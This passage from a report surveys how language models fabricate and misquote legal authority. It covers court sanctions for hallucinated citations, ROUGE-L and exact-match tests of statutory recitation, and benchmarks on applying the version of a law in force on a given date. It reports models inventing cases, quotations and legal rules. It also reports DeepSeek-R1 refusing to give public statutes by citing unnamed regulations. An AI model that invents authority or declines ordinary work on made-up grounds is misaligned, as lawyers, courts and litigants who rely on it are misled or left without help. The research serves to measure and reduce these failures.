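Rule 11 covers people who file papers, so it offers no remedy when a judge relies on invented material. The usual remedy is review by a higher court. On November 5, 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law. Charlotin lists the use of AI in that case as implied. He includes some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls including them a judgment call. Such entries are weaker evidence of AI use than a lawyer's admission.

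Invented cases can also get into court opinions because judges have to describe them. In an editor's note to *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, a Tennessee decision of November 2025, one legal publisher explained that the invalid citations remain in the text as part of the official record but no longer have links. A search for such a citation will therefore find it in a genuine opinion. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at first listed three of the fake cases in their own table of authorities, but they caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

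Some courts have responded with rules. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The state is probably Florida, because the docket number, SC2026-0673, is in the format that the Florida Supreme Court uses. The federal Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for AI, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The Ninth Circuit has required certification from only one firm, for two years as part of a sanction.

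Lawyers already have a duty to check. The High Court in *Ayinde* told those who use AI for research to compare the results with authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments. The judges in *Noland* wanted the responsible lawyer to have personally read every citation in a filing. The new rules mainly add a reminder at filing and make it harder to plead ignorance. Depending on a rule's wording, a filer could truthfully certify that section 188(3) exists and is accurately cited while still describing a power as a duty.

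### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes a decision in his database if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations. He says the database does not track all fake citations and is still a work in progress.

He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotes, misrepresented sources and outdated advice, and notes whether each concerns case law, a legal norm, scholarly writing or a party's own exhibits. Outdated advice includes reliance on repealed law, as in the Colorado case with $25,000 in costs. These categories largely match four of the six failures described at the start: fabricated authority, misquotation, misrepresentation and the wrong version. None covers an answer that omits a relevant provision, and a court may never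 notice the omission.

Charlotin's page gave a total of 1,455 cases when he updated it on May 17, 2026. After the October 10 update, Vaquill found a total of 2,184 there, including 1,492 from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* gives 2,203, probably taken from the same list slightly later.

People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries. Vaquill counted 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers, with one entry in both groups. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) found 160 self-represented cases and 114 lawyer cases a year earlier. The self-represented share has barely changed, from 58 percent then to 60 percent in October 2026.

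Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers' firms. Of 129 firms and government offices in her sample, half were solo practices and 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers had filed the papers in 56 percent of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31 percent. Small practices may check less because they have less time and fewer research subscriptions, as Schwartz's firm did. But small and solo practices also make up much of the American legal profession, so their 90 percent share of the sample does not by itself show that their lawyers make this mistake more often. Lawyers at larger employers make it too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court confirmed an opponent's complaint that a government lawyer had filed fabricated quotations.

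The database contains little information about the AI systems involved. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries for US lawyers list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is the most commonly named product, but that name has covered many models since 2022. AI may not have been the cause in at least one entry, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, where the court later accepted a technical audit that pointed to human error.

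### Does the count measure how often models err?

The steep rise in the number of entries does not by itself show that AI is getting worse. The *Noland* judges came close to drawing that conclusion when they cited a *Forbes* article reporting that OpenAI's newest models hallucinated 30 to 50 percent of the time, but those figures came from company tests, not court filings.

The number of entries is roughly a product of four things:

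entries = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share that someone detects × share of those that lead to a decision Charlotin finds

Of the two factors, only the share of AI-assisted filings with a false citation depends on the model's accuracy, and it also depends on whether the filer checks. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the count of entries can't be converted into an error rate. If AI-assisted filings increased tenfold while the share with a false citation halved, entries would rise fivefold.

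Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT invented far fewer case citations in late 2025 than in 2023, but over much the same period Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 to 207. Liu and colleagues also measured a rise in invented citations between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which could explain a little of the latest increase in Vaquill's count, but not most of it.

Detection has changed as well. Avianca's lawyers found the fakes in 2023, while in *Noland*, *Farris* and *Withers* the judges found them, and judges now know what to look for. More people also report cases to Charlotin, who credits one contributor with 12 of the 50 entries from November 2025. But many fakes still go unnoticed. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case, the judge observed that the opposing party had no lawyer and so could not have been expected to spot the false citations. Since people without lawyers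 can rarely check a brief against Westlaw, false citations in briefs filed against them are probably among the least likely to be counted.

### Do sanctions deter?

Judges say they intend these orders to deter others. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina meant its sanctions against a lawyer with about 40 years' experience as a "lesson learned" for the whole bar. When news of *Mata* broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the mistake. He later called that assumption naive in a note on *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

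The figures partly support him. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and the 2026 count had reached 361 by early October. The Thomson Reuters survey cited earlier found that AI use in legal practice nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so wider use alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold increase. Better detection must explain part of it, but an increase this large would be surprising if most lawyers had learned from *Mata* to check their citations.

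Repeat offenders are more direct evidence of whether penalties deter lawyers, provided that the second filing came after the first reprimand. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case each, one of them with four in 30 days, which may have been too quick for any penalty to take effect. The order of events is clearer for one of the lawyers in *Withers*, who apologized to Aycock's court in January 2026 and two months later submitted papers with invented material to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana, which also sanctioned her. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reports that Aycock had penalized a different lawyer in December 2025, but the *Withers* briefs were already on file by then, so that order could not have deterred the lawyers in *Withers*.

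Penalties may deter more lawyers than the database can show, because it doesn't record those who read about *Mata* and began checking their citations. Growth in entries has also slowed. At the pace of its first nine months, 2026 would end with about 465 US entries involving lawyers, a little over twice the 2025 figure. Worldwide, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712 in late December 2025. His list then grew by about five entries a day until October 2026, with about the same rate before and after mid-May. If AI use kept growing over those months, the steady rate could mean that a smaller share of filings contained fabricated citations. Penalties might explain the steady rate, but so might better models, checking software or the limits of what one person can catalogue.

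Sanctions can only deter people who know about the risk. The lawyer in *Noland* pleaded ignorance in 2025, and a lawyer in *Withers* was still doing so in January 2026. Such pleas may be self-serving, and Castel rejected Schwartz's. Knowing the risk does not always deter lawyers either, as the city's lawyer in *Withers* ignored her own firm's policy. Most entries also do not end in a heavy penalty. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a sum above $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Some of the others are orders to explain that may still lead to a penalty. Self-represented litigants are a larger group, and courts have less to threaten them with because they have no licence to lose. In one Washington case, the fine was $100 for an invented case and an invented legal norm.

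The legal ethics blog post *Court Sanctions Lawyers From Both Sides In The Same Lawsuit* (2026) describes penalties as becoming harsher. On June 3, 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche*, after fake cases and quotations in their briefs had been passed off as typing errors, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The judges wrote that a prompt admission and apology might have earned the lawyers a lighter sanction. The Fifth Circuit had made the same point in February when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. These orders give lawyers a clear reason to report a fake citation at once if they discover it after filing, but it is much less certain whether the orders lead more lawyers to check before filing.

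## Are the quoted words the official words?

When an answer puts a provision in quotation marks, readers take the words to be the legislature's own. The briefs in *Noland* and *Farris* cited real sources but quoted sentences that those sources do not contain. To measure how often models misquote legislation, researchers ask them to reproduce a provision, either by reciting it from memory or by copying it from the prompt, and compare the result with the official text. A model can be poor at reciting and nearly perfect at copying, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which task was tested.

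### Which differences count

Verbatim accuracy is how closely a quotation matches the official text in wording and word order. Since even government copies can differ slightly, as the two copies of the WARN Act do, a tester has to decide which differences to ignore.

Differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks are easy to handle. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), a test of how models handle basic legal text, ignored case and whitespace. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed quotation marks and stray symbols before scoring.

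A test also needs rules for numbering and subsections. One model may print "(3)" before the text and another may not, and a request for a whole section leaves it unclear whether to include the subsections. For *CLAW*, a benchmark of Chinese legislation, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models to leave out the article number. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked only for provisions with no subdivisions, so there was only one right amount of text.

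Ellipses and square brackets are harder to check because lawyers use them to mark deliberate changes. A scorer can split a quotation at each ellipsis and check that the pieces appear in the official text in the right order. That check would pass "No notice under this chapter shall be required …" as a quotation from the WARN Act's disaster exception. Every word is official, but the ellipsis omits the condition that a natural disaster caused the closing, so the Act appears to require no notice from anyone. A scorer that skips all bracketed text to allow for changes of capitalization, as in "[a]n employer", would also accept "[may]" where the law has "shall".

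### Exact match, edit distance and ROUGE-L

The strictest score is exact match, which is 1 if the two texts are identical after the agreed clean-up and 0 otherwise. A missing comma therefore scores 0, the same as an invented provision.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Testers can count it in characters or words, and often divide it by the length of the text to compare long provisions with short ones.

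ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for judging summaries, is the usual score for recitation. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is an F1 built from precision and recall:

precision = LCS ÷ number of words in the answer

recall = LCS ÷ number of words in the official text

Their F1 simplifies to:

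ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS ÷ (number of words in the answer + number of words in the official text)

The owner of the flooded factory had a duty under § 2102(b)(3), which begins, "An employer relying on this subsection shall give as much notice as is practicable". If a model changes "shall" to "may" in this 14-word clause, the other 13 words still match in order, so precision and recall are both 13 ÷ 14 and ROUGE-L is 0.93. The edit distance is 4 characters out of 82. The table compares that answer with three others.

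| Answer | Exact match | Word edits | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official clause | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| The clause with "may" for "shall" | No | 1 | 0.93 |
| "An employer … shall give as much notice as is practicable" | No | 4 | 0.83 |
| "Employers who rely on this subsection must give as much notice as they can" | No | 6 | 0.57 |

An employer who could have given notice but gave none would break the official rule but comply with the altered one. Yet the altered clause scores higher on ROUGE-L than an accurate quotation with a marked omission, and much higher than a paraphrase that keeps the duty. ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, but a few words in a statute, such as "shall", "not", "unless" and "or", determine much of what the rule requires. A tester who uses ROUGE-L therefore needs to check those words and any numbers separately.

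The score also falls when a model adds text. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for Article 63 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, and it returned Article 62 followed by the exact text of Article 63. Recall is 1, but Article 62 is more than twice as long as Article 63, so ROUGE-L, counted in Chinese characters, is about 0.46. A reader could find the right text in that answer, whereas the answer with "may" would mislead anyone who relied on it.

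### Recitation from memory

In 2023, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on 530 sections of the U.S. Code, and it did not reproduce any of them exactly.

Two years later, Xu and colleagues collected all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions and split them into 64,849 entries, down to the subparagraph. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, the models had to recite a provision given its number and the law's name and date. They recited undivided articles significantly better than articles with paragraphs and subparagraphs.

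In the other task, the model got the text and had to name its article, paragraph and subparagraph. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8 percent of the time. Averaged across the models, accuracy for the article and paragraph together was about a third of accuracy for the article alone. These figures measure whether a model can identify where a text belongs, not whether it can recite it, but a lawyer who needs a pinpoint citation needs both. The four best models at naming the article all came from Chinese developers. Xu and colleagues suggest that how often a text appears in training may matter more than the model's size.

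DeepSeek-R1's recitations went wrong in several ways:

- For the article on prosecution in the Criminal Procedure Law, it gave the correct text and then added altered sentences from another article. In the official text, certain seized assets go to the state treasury. In the model's version, they go to the court.
- For one article of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, it invented a rule about people stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure. The real article is about permanent residents.
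- For one paragraph of the Administrative Litigation Law, it gave the next paragraph instead, although it recited that next paragraph correctly when asked for it.
- For some public statutes, it refused to answer. In one case, it cited unnamed "relevant regulations" that supposedly prevented it from giving the text.

Only the invented rule shows that the model may not have learned the text at all. A refusal usually scores close to zero too, so a low average can come from refusals as well as poor recall.

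Lan and colleagues used a narrower body of law, with 3,165 provisions from China's Labour Law and related legislation. They told 26 models to give the official wording without paraphrase or explanation. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo had the highest ROUGE-L, 0.66. Lan and colleagues' own small model, trained on labour law, came second with 0.56. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 and GPT-4o 0.17. Several older models built for Chinese law scored below 0.20, so building a model for legal use does not guarantee that it can quote legislation.

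### German provisions in 2026

The most recent of these tests includes much stronger models. In November 2026, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues reported in *GPBAM* how well 32 models recited 200 provisions of German law. The first 100 are the provisions German courts cite most often, and the other 100 are those that appear most often in the sample solutions to 81 practice exam cases in public law. Both sets draw heavily on the Civil Code and the Code of Administrative Court Procedure.

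Each prompt asked for the exact wording of a named provision, such as § 154 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, in its latest version and without warnings or an introduction. If a model could not give the text, it was to write the most detailed summary it could. The researchers compared each answer with a stored copy of the provision and reported ROUGE-L multiplied by 100. The table shows some of the results, along with each model's score for writing full legal opinions on the 81 cases from memory.

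| Model | Provisions courts cite most | Provisions in exam solutions | Legal opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.8 | 74.9 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.1 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.1 | 23.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 34.4 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20.3 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.4 | 21.7 | 34.8 |
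| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.4 | 34.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.8 | 18.4 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 90.0 on the provisions that courts cite most, far above the median of about 17. Only three models scored above 50 on that set, and 26 of the 32 scored below 30. On the exam provisions, Opus 5 was just behind Gemini 3.7 Flash. Unlike the other models, Opus 5 ran inside an agent program that added its own instructions, though the transcripts show no access to anything beyond the prompt file.

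Opus 5's score of 90 could mean that it recited most provisions perfectly and a few badly, or that it made a small mistake in nearly all of them, so the score doesn't show how many it recited correctly. Zubaer and colleagues give no exact-match rate, which would distinguish the two. Anyone who wants to quote the law from the model's memory needs to know which it is, because small mistakes in nearly every provision would make nearly every quotation unsafe.

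The lowest scores probably overstate how much the weakest models can reproduce from memory. Any two passages of German legal prose share common words and stock phrases, some in the same order, so even a wrong or invented provision will usually score above zero. Summaries also get partial credit.

All 200 provisions are among the most cited in their field. They probably appear many times in the models' training data, in judgments and textbooks as well as in the statutes. Models are likely to recite obscure provisions less accurately, so the figure of 90 is closer to a best case than to an average for German law.

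### Copying from the prompt

When a lawyer pastes a provision into the prompt, the model doesn't have to produce it from memory, but it still has to find the right words and copy them exactly. Early models often failed at this. Blair-Stanek and colleagues noticed that GPT-3, given the full text of a tax section and a question about subparagraph (C), sometimes answered from subparagraph (D).

The BLT benchmark puts one or more sections of the U.S. Code in the prompt and asks for the exact text at a given citation. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model copied the text from the prompt, because the U.S. Code was almost certainly in its training data. The researchers therefore ran a second version with a small change to the requested provision. Where possible, they raised or lowered a number by one. Otherwise, they changed a cross-reference, swapped "and" with "or", or swapped "shall"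 with "may". If none of these changes was possible, they inserted a short exception.

When the prompt contains an altered version of a provision, a model that returns the altered text has used the prompt. If it returns the original wording, that wording must have come from memory, because it is not in the prompt. Such a model could be given a newly amended law and still quote the old one.

GPT-4-turbo returned the original text in 4.4 percent of 1,000 short prompts, Claude 2.1 in 1.7 percent, GPT-4o in 1 percent and Google's chat-bison in 0.4 percent. Many other errors came from returning the wrong subsection. In the main test, GPT-4-turbo correctly copied 84 of 100 unaltered provisions and 77 of 100 altered ones. It gave the original wording for seven of the altered provisions, enough to account for the whole difference. GPT-4 correctly copied 93 of each kind, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97.

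Long prompts caused far more errors than memory of the original wording did. GPT-4o returned 94 percent of altered provisions correctly in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but only 28 percent in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, it gave the original wording only once in 100 prompts. Training on 9,900 examples from the benchmark raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on altered provisions in short prompts from 56 to 100 percent.

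Anthropic and other companies have long since replaced these models, which date from 2022 to 2024. In the Thai study of 2026, 13 open-weight models lost points when they were given the wrong version of a law, so they must have relied at least partly on the supplied text. This is indirect evidence that newer models use a provision they are given, but it doesn't show that they would quote it word for word.

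A model with web search can also fail by copying accurately from the wrong page. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with web search, for Article 82 of China's Securities Law as it stood on August 31, 2014. The model found a page from December 1998 and quoted that version of Article 82, which covers takeover bids. By 2014, Article 82 banned misusing public funds to trade securities, and the takeover rule had moved to Article 89.

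### Does recitation measure legal ability?

Zubaer and colleagues found that models that recite legal provisions accurately also tend to write good legal opinions. Three LLM judges scored each opinion against the exam course's solution. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between the opinion scores and recitation of the exam provisions was 0.92, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. For recitation of the provisions that courts cite most, the correlation was 0.81.

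General ability explains part of this, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. But the correlation was still 0.75 for the exam provisions after adjusting for a general index of model capability. Mistral Large 3, for example, scores low on that index but recites better than any other open-weight model in the study, and its opinions are better than those of many models with higher index scores.

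Giving models the wording of the law improved their opinions only slightly, which suggests that not knowing the wording was not the main reason the opinions were poor. Zubaer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with the full text of 91 percent of the provisions cited in the solution included in the prompt. Scores rose by 2 to 6 points out of 100, and the rise was statistically significant for six of the seven models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the seven, gained 4.1 points, about an eighth of its 32.7-point gap to Claude Opus 5.

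The wording itself did help. When the researchers gave three of the models only the names of the same provisions, the gains disappeared. The slightly different instructions that accompanied the supplied law are therefore unlikely to explain the gains. But even with the text in the prompt, no model's opinions cited more than 41 percent of the provisions in the solutions.

Ordinary retrieval had a smaller and less reliable effect. The researchers tried eight search methods on a collection of 113,362 federal and Bavarian provisions. The weakest found 3.5 percent of the provisions the solutions cite and the best found 23.9 percent, partly because it could return 50 passages instead of ten. The largest gain over no retrieval was again 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any method. The searches found so little partly because exam cases raise legal doctrines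 that the statutes seldom name. Doctrinal terms appear in 38.5 percent of the court decisions in the researchers' collection but in only 0.39 percent of the statute passages.

This suggests that the correlation is high because a model trained on a provision often enough to recite it has probably also been trained on many judgments and commentaries that apply it. Including the provision in a prompt supplies its wording but not those applications. Recitation would then be a sign of legal knowledge rather than its main cause. The experiment did not include the two strongest models, so it can't show how much they depend on memorized text.

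A correlation across 32 very different models also doesn't reliably predict how any two of them compare. Llama 4 Maverick ranked fifth at reciting the provisions that courts cite most but 20th at writing opinions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked 13th and eighth. In Xu and colleagues' test, Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at naming the article a text came from but seventh of ten at analysing cases. In Lan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o recited far less accurately than Hunyuan-turbo (0.17 against 0.66) but scored higher on both case-analysis tasks. The judge in that test was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured GPT-4o.

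Training can also improve recitation much more than legal ability. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 51,236 examples, including both recitation and case analysis, to build their labour-law model. Its recitation score rose from 0.19 to 0.56, but its case-analysis score rose only from 0.56 to 0.59 on the task without statutes and from 0.58 to 0.65 on the task with them. A developer who reports better recitation after this kind of training still needs separate evidence that the model reasons better about the law.

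## Did the model apply the version in force on the relevant date?

A model can quote a provision word for word and still get the law wrong if the quotation comes from a version that does not apply to the facts. To catch this error, a tester needs to know when each version was in force, when the relevant events happened, and which legal rule determines the version that applies to those events.

### Versions, dates and rules of applicability

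Each version of a provision has a start date and an end date, except that the current version has no end date yet. A version is in force on date *t* if:

start date ≤ *t* ≤ end date

A case often involves several dates, such as the signing of a contract, its breach and the trial. A rule of applicability determines which date counts, and therefore which version of the law applies. The date when someone asks the question usually doesn't matter.

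Section 574b of the German Civil Code lets a tenant object to a landlord's notice of termination on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, text form, such as an email, has been enough, according to the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025). In a question Prior and colleagues based on this change, a tenant receives notice on February 10, 2025 and objects by email ten days later, and the landlord rejects the objection because it is not a signed letter. The objection is valid, but it would have been invalid a year earlier.

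Courts usually apply the law in force when the events of a case happened, because people can only follow rules that exist when they act. There are three main exceptions.

New rules of procedure usually apply from the day they take effect, even in cases about older events, so a court hearing a 2015 dispute today follows today's rules on evidence. The Act that changed § 574b also changed how German tax offices deliver notices electronically. The Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the Act as parliament passed it, applies the new delivery rule to notices issued after December 31, 2025, whatever tax year they concern.

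**Transitional clauses.** A legislature can specify which cases a new rule covers. The same Act cut the time businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, including for older invoices whose ten years had not yet run out. It also changed the rule for commercial leases, and Arnold (2024) explains in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete* that leases of more than a year signed from January 1, 2025 need only text form. Older leases stayed under the old rule until January 1, 2026, but amendments to them agreed in 2025 already came under the new one. Two versions of § 578 therefore applied throughout 2025.

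If the criminal law changes between an offence and the judgment, courts in Germany and many other countries apply the version most favourable to the defendant. The right version may therefore have been enacted after the offence.

### Two opposite errors

A model that tells the tenant of February 2025 to send a signed letter is applying wording that an amendment had already repealed. Prior and colleagues call this post-cutoff staleness because it typically happens when the amendment comes after the end of the model's training data.

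The opposite error, which Prior and colleagues call recency bias, is to apply the current wording of a law to earlier facts. In another of their questions, a police officer stops a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, because police had to ask the judge in such cases until August 24, 2017. A model that relies on the current Code of Criminal Procedure will wrongly answer that it was lawful.

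A newer model or a web search can correct outdated answers, at least until the next amendment. Neither reliably prevents a model from applying current law to an earlier date, and both can make that error more likely by giving the model more of the current text.

### How the Munich researchers built their questions

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair of the Technical University of Munich presented their study at ICAIL 2026, a conference on AI and law. They took provisions from six German statutes: the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code.

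A program picked a provision at random and gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview two successive versions of it. Gemini checked whether the amendment changed something substantive, such as a right, a deadline or an amount. If it did, Gemini wrote a short case with a date in the facts and a reference answer. Picking provisions at random kept the set from filling up with textbook cases that models have probably seen in training.

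Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 drafts and accepted 312. They rejected questions with legal errors in the answer, questions that bundled several issues together, and questions where the old and new versions led to the same result. The accepted questions fall into three groups:

- 115 post-cutoff questions, which depend on amendments made after November 1, 2024
- 113 pre-amendment questions, which depend on an older version of one provision
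- 84 multi-provision questions, which require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version

One multi-provision question concerns an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020 and cost a company €1.2 million. At the time, the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model using current law would wrongly award the full €1.2 million.

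### Four settings and a date filter

ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the post-cutoff questions, because their training data ended before the amendments. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the other two groups. Each model worked from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval that filter by date. The retrieval settings work as follows:

1. A pattern-matching program finds the date in the question. For the tenant, that is February 2025.
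2. The program removes every version that was not in force on that date, including the old § 574b.
3. The model names the statute that applies, here the Civil Code.
4. In one setting, software picks the six passages closest in meaning to the question. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks sections from it.
5. The model receives the full text of those sections and answers the question.

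An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, legal basis and choice of version. The table gives the percentage of answers with a perfect score for outcome / reasoning / version.

| Model and questions | From memory | Web search | Filter, closest passages | Filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, post-cutoff | 40 / 0 / 14 | 47 / 3 / 17 | 83 / 50 / 75 | 83 / 46 / 73 |
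| Claude Sonnet 3.7, post-cutoff | 24 / 0 / 5 | 63 / 17 / 56 | 87 / 51 / 70 | 83 / 50 / 71 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, pre-amendment | 50 / 12 / 35 | 47 / 26 / 45 | 73 / 45 / 56 | 73 / 48 / 48 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, multi-provision | 43 / 5 / 18 | 39 / 8 / 31 | 57 / 18 / 40 | 62 / 29 / 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-amendment | 35 / 4 / 15 | 64 / 42 / 63 | 79 / 53 / 73 | 81 / 49 / 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multi-provision | 26 / 0 / 10 | 64 / 32 / 58 | 74 / 29 / 52 | 79 / 37 / 67 |
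| DeepSeek v3.2, pre-amendment | 37 / 4 / 12 | 40 / 5 / 15 | 50 / 34 / 48 | 44 / 26 / 47 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, multi-provision | 27 / 0 / 10 | 30 / 1 / 11 | 39 / 7 / 30 | 45 / 12 / 32 |

### Right outcomes with wrong reasoning

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 percent of the post-cutoff questions, but none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. Prior and colleagues explain that many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a random guess on those is right half the time.

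The reviewers had removed questions where the old and new versions gave the same result, so a model that correctly applied the old text would get every yes-or-no question wrong, which is worse than guessing. ChatGPT-5.1's 46 correct outcomes must therefore include lucky guesses and bad arguments that reached the right result, and perhaps a few cases where it knew about the amendment. Only 16 of its 115 answers had a perfect score for version, so at least 30 of the correct outcomes came from answers without one.

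The 0 percent figure counts only perfect scores. The model's average reasoning score was about 0.2, so some answers were partly right. Perfect reasoning was uncommon even with the right text, and the date filter raised its rate to no more than 53 percent in any row of the table.

The scores from memory are probably too low for the more cautious models, because the table counts both refusals and confident statements of repealed law as failures, though a refusal is much safer for someone relying on the answer. The prompt instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although none were provided in this setting, and to give a fixed refusal if they lacked information. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 pre-amendment questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 post-cutoff ones. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused.

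### Why the date filter did better than web search

The filtered settings beat web search on outcomes in every row of the table. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring recent pages and so returning current law for old cases. That can't be the whole reason, because favouring recent pages should help with the post-cutoff questions, and web search did worse there too. Web pages also mix statutes with commentary and often cut provisions short. The filtered settings also searched the database from which the researchers had drawn the questions, so the text they needed was always there.

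Part of the gain may therefore come from using a clean collection of statutes, regardless of their dates. Prior and colleagues tested this by removing the filter for a subset of questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figures.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) measured the effect of the version separately. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 209 questions about past figures in the French tax code. A simpler question of the same kind would be "What was the standard corporate tax rate in 2018?" The rate was 33⅓ percent then and is 25 percent now. On average, the models named both the right article and the right figure 3.0 percent of the time from memory, 2.7 percent when given the current text of the right article, and 99.1 percent when given the version in force on the relevant date. When the system had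 to find both the article and the version, the score was 98.3 percent.

The low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in practice, as Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge. They kept only questions that no model had answered in four attempts, and in all but one of these the current text lacks the correct figure. The high scores are better evidence, because they show that even small models can read a figure from the right version. But looking up one number is much easier than deciding a case. In the Munich study, models given filtered text still got between 13 and 61 percent of outcomes wrong.

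### Do models prefer newer law?

Prior and colleagues tested for recency bias by splitting the pre-amendment and multi-provision questions at October 30, 2014, the midpoint of fact dates running from 2005 to 2024. Average scores were 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the more recent facts. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. The researchers call their evidence mixed and don't claim that the models have a built-in preference for newer law.

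The comparison could not have revealed a preference for newer law, because every question in both halves requires superseded text. A model that always applied today's law would fail equally in both halves and show no gap. The web search result shows that the models did worse on older facts when they had to find the law online. To show a preference for newer law, researchers need to record which version each wrong answer relied on.

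Poor recall of older texts could also lead a model to wrongly apply current wording. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite Chinese provisions as they stood after 13 amendments between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones.

### Two Chinese benchmarks

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,800 questions about time in Chinese law. The table shows the results for the two best models, both using extended reasoning. Scores are accuracy or F1, out of 100.

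| Task | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date a version took effect | 485 | 81 | 86 |
| Name the version in force on a date | 452 | 59 | 61 |
| Say whether a version was in force on a date | 480 | 91 | 93 |
| Say how two events relate in time | 450 | 93 | 88 |
| Count the days between two events | 550 | 98 | 99 |
| Put four events in order | 500 | 98 | 98 |
| Find events near or between given events | 594 | 86 | 89 |
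| Decide whether a legal right has lapsed | 180 | 69 | 74 |
| Decide whether the time limit for suing has passed | 109 | 70 | 74 |

Naming the version in force was the hardest task for both models, but the score partly measures knowledge of titles. A correct answer needs the exact label, such as "(2009 Amendment)", or no label if the original law still applied. In 85 percent of errors, averaged over all models and settings, the model named the right law with the wrong label. A model could know what the 2009 text requires without being able to name it, or the reverse.

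The models scored high on identifying event dates and their order, so if they apply the wrong version of the law to a case, misreading the dates is probably not the main reason.

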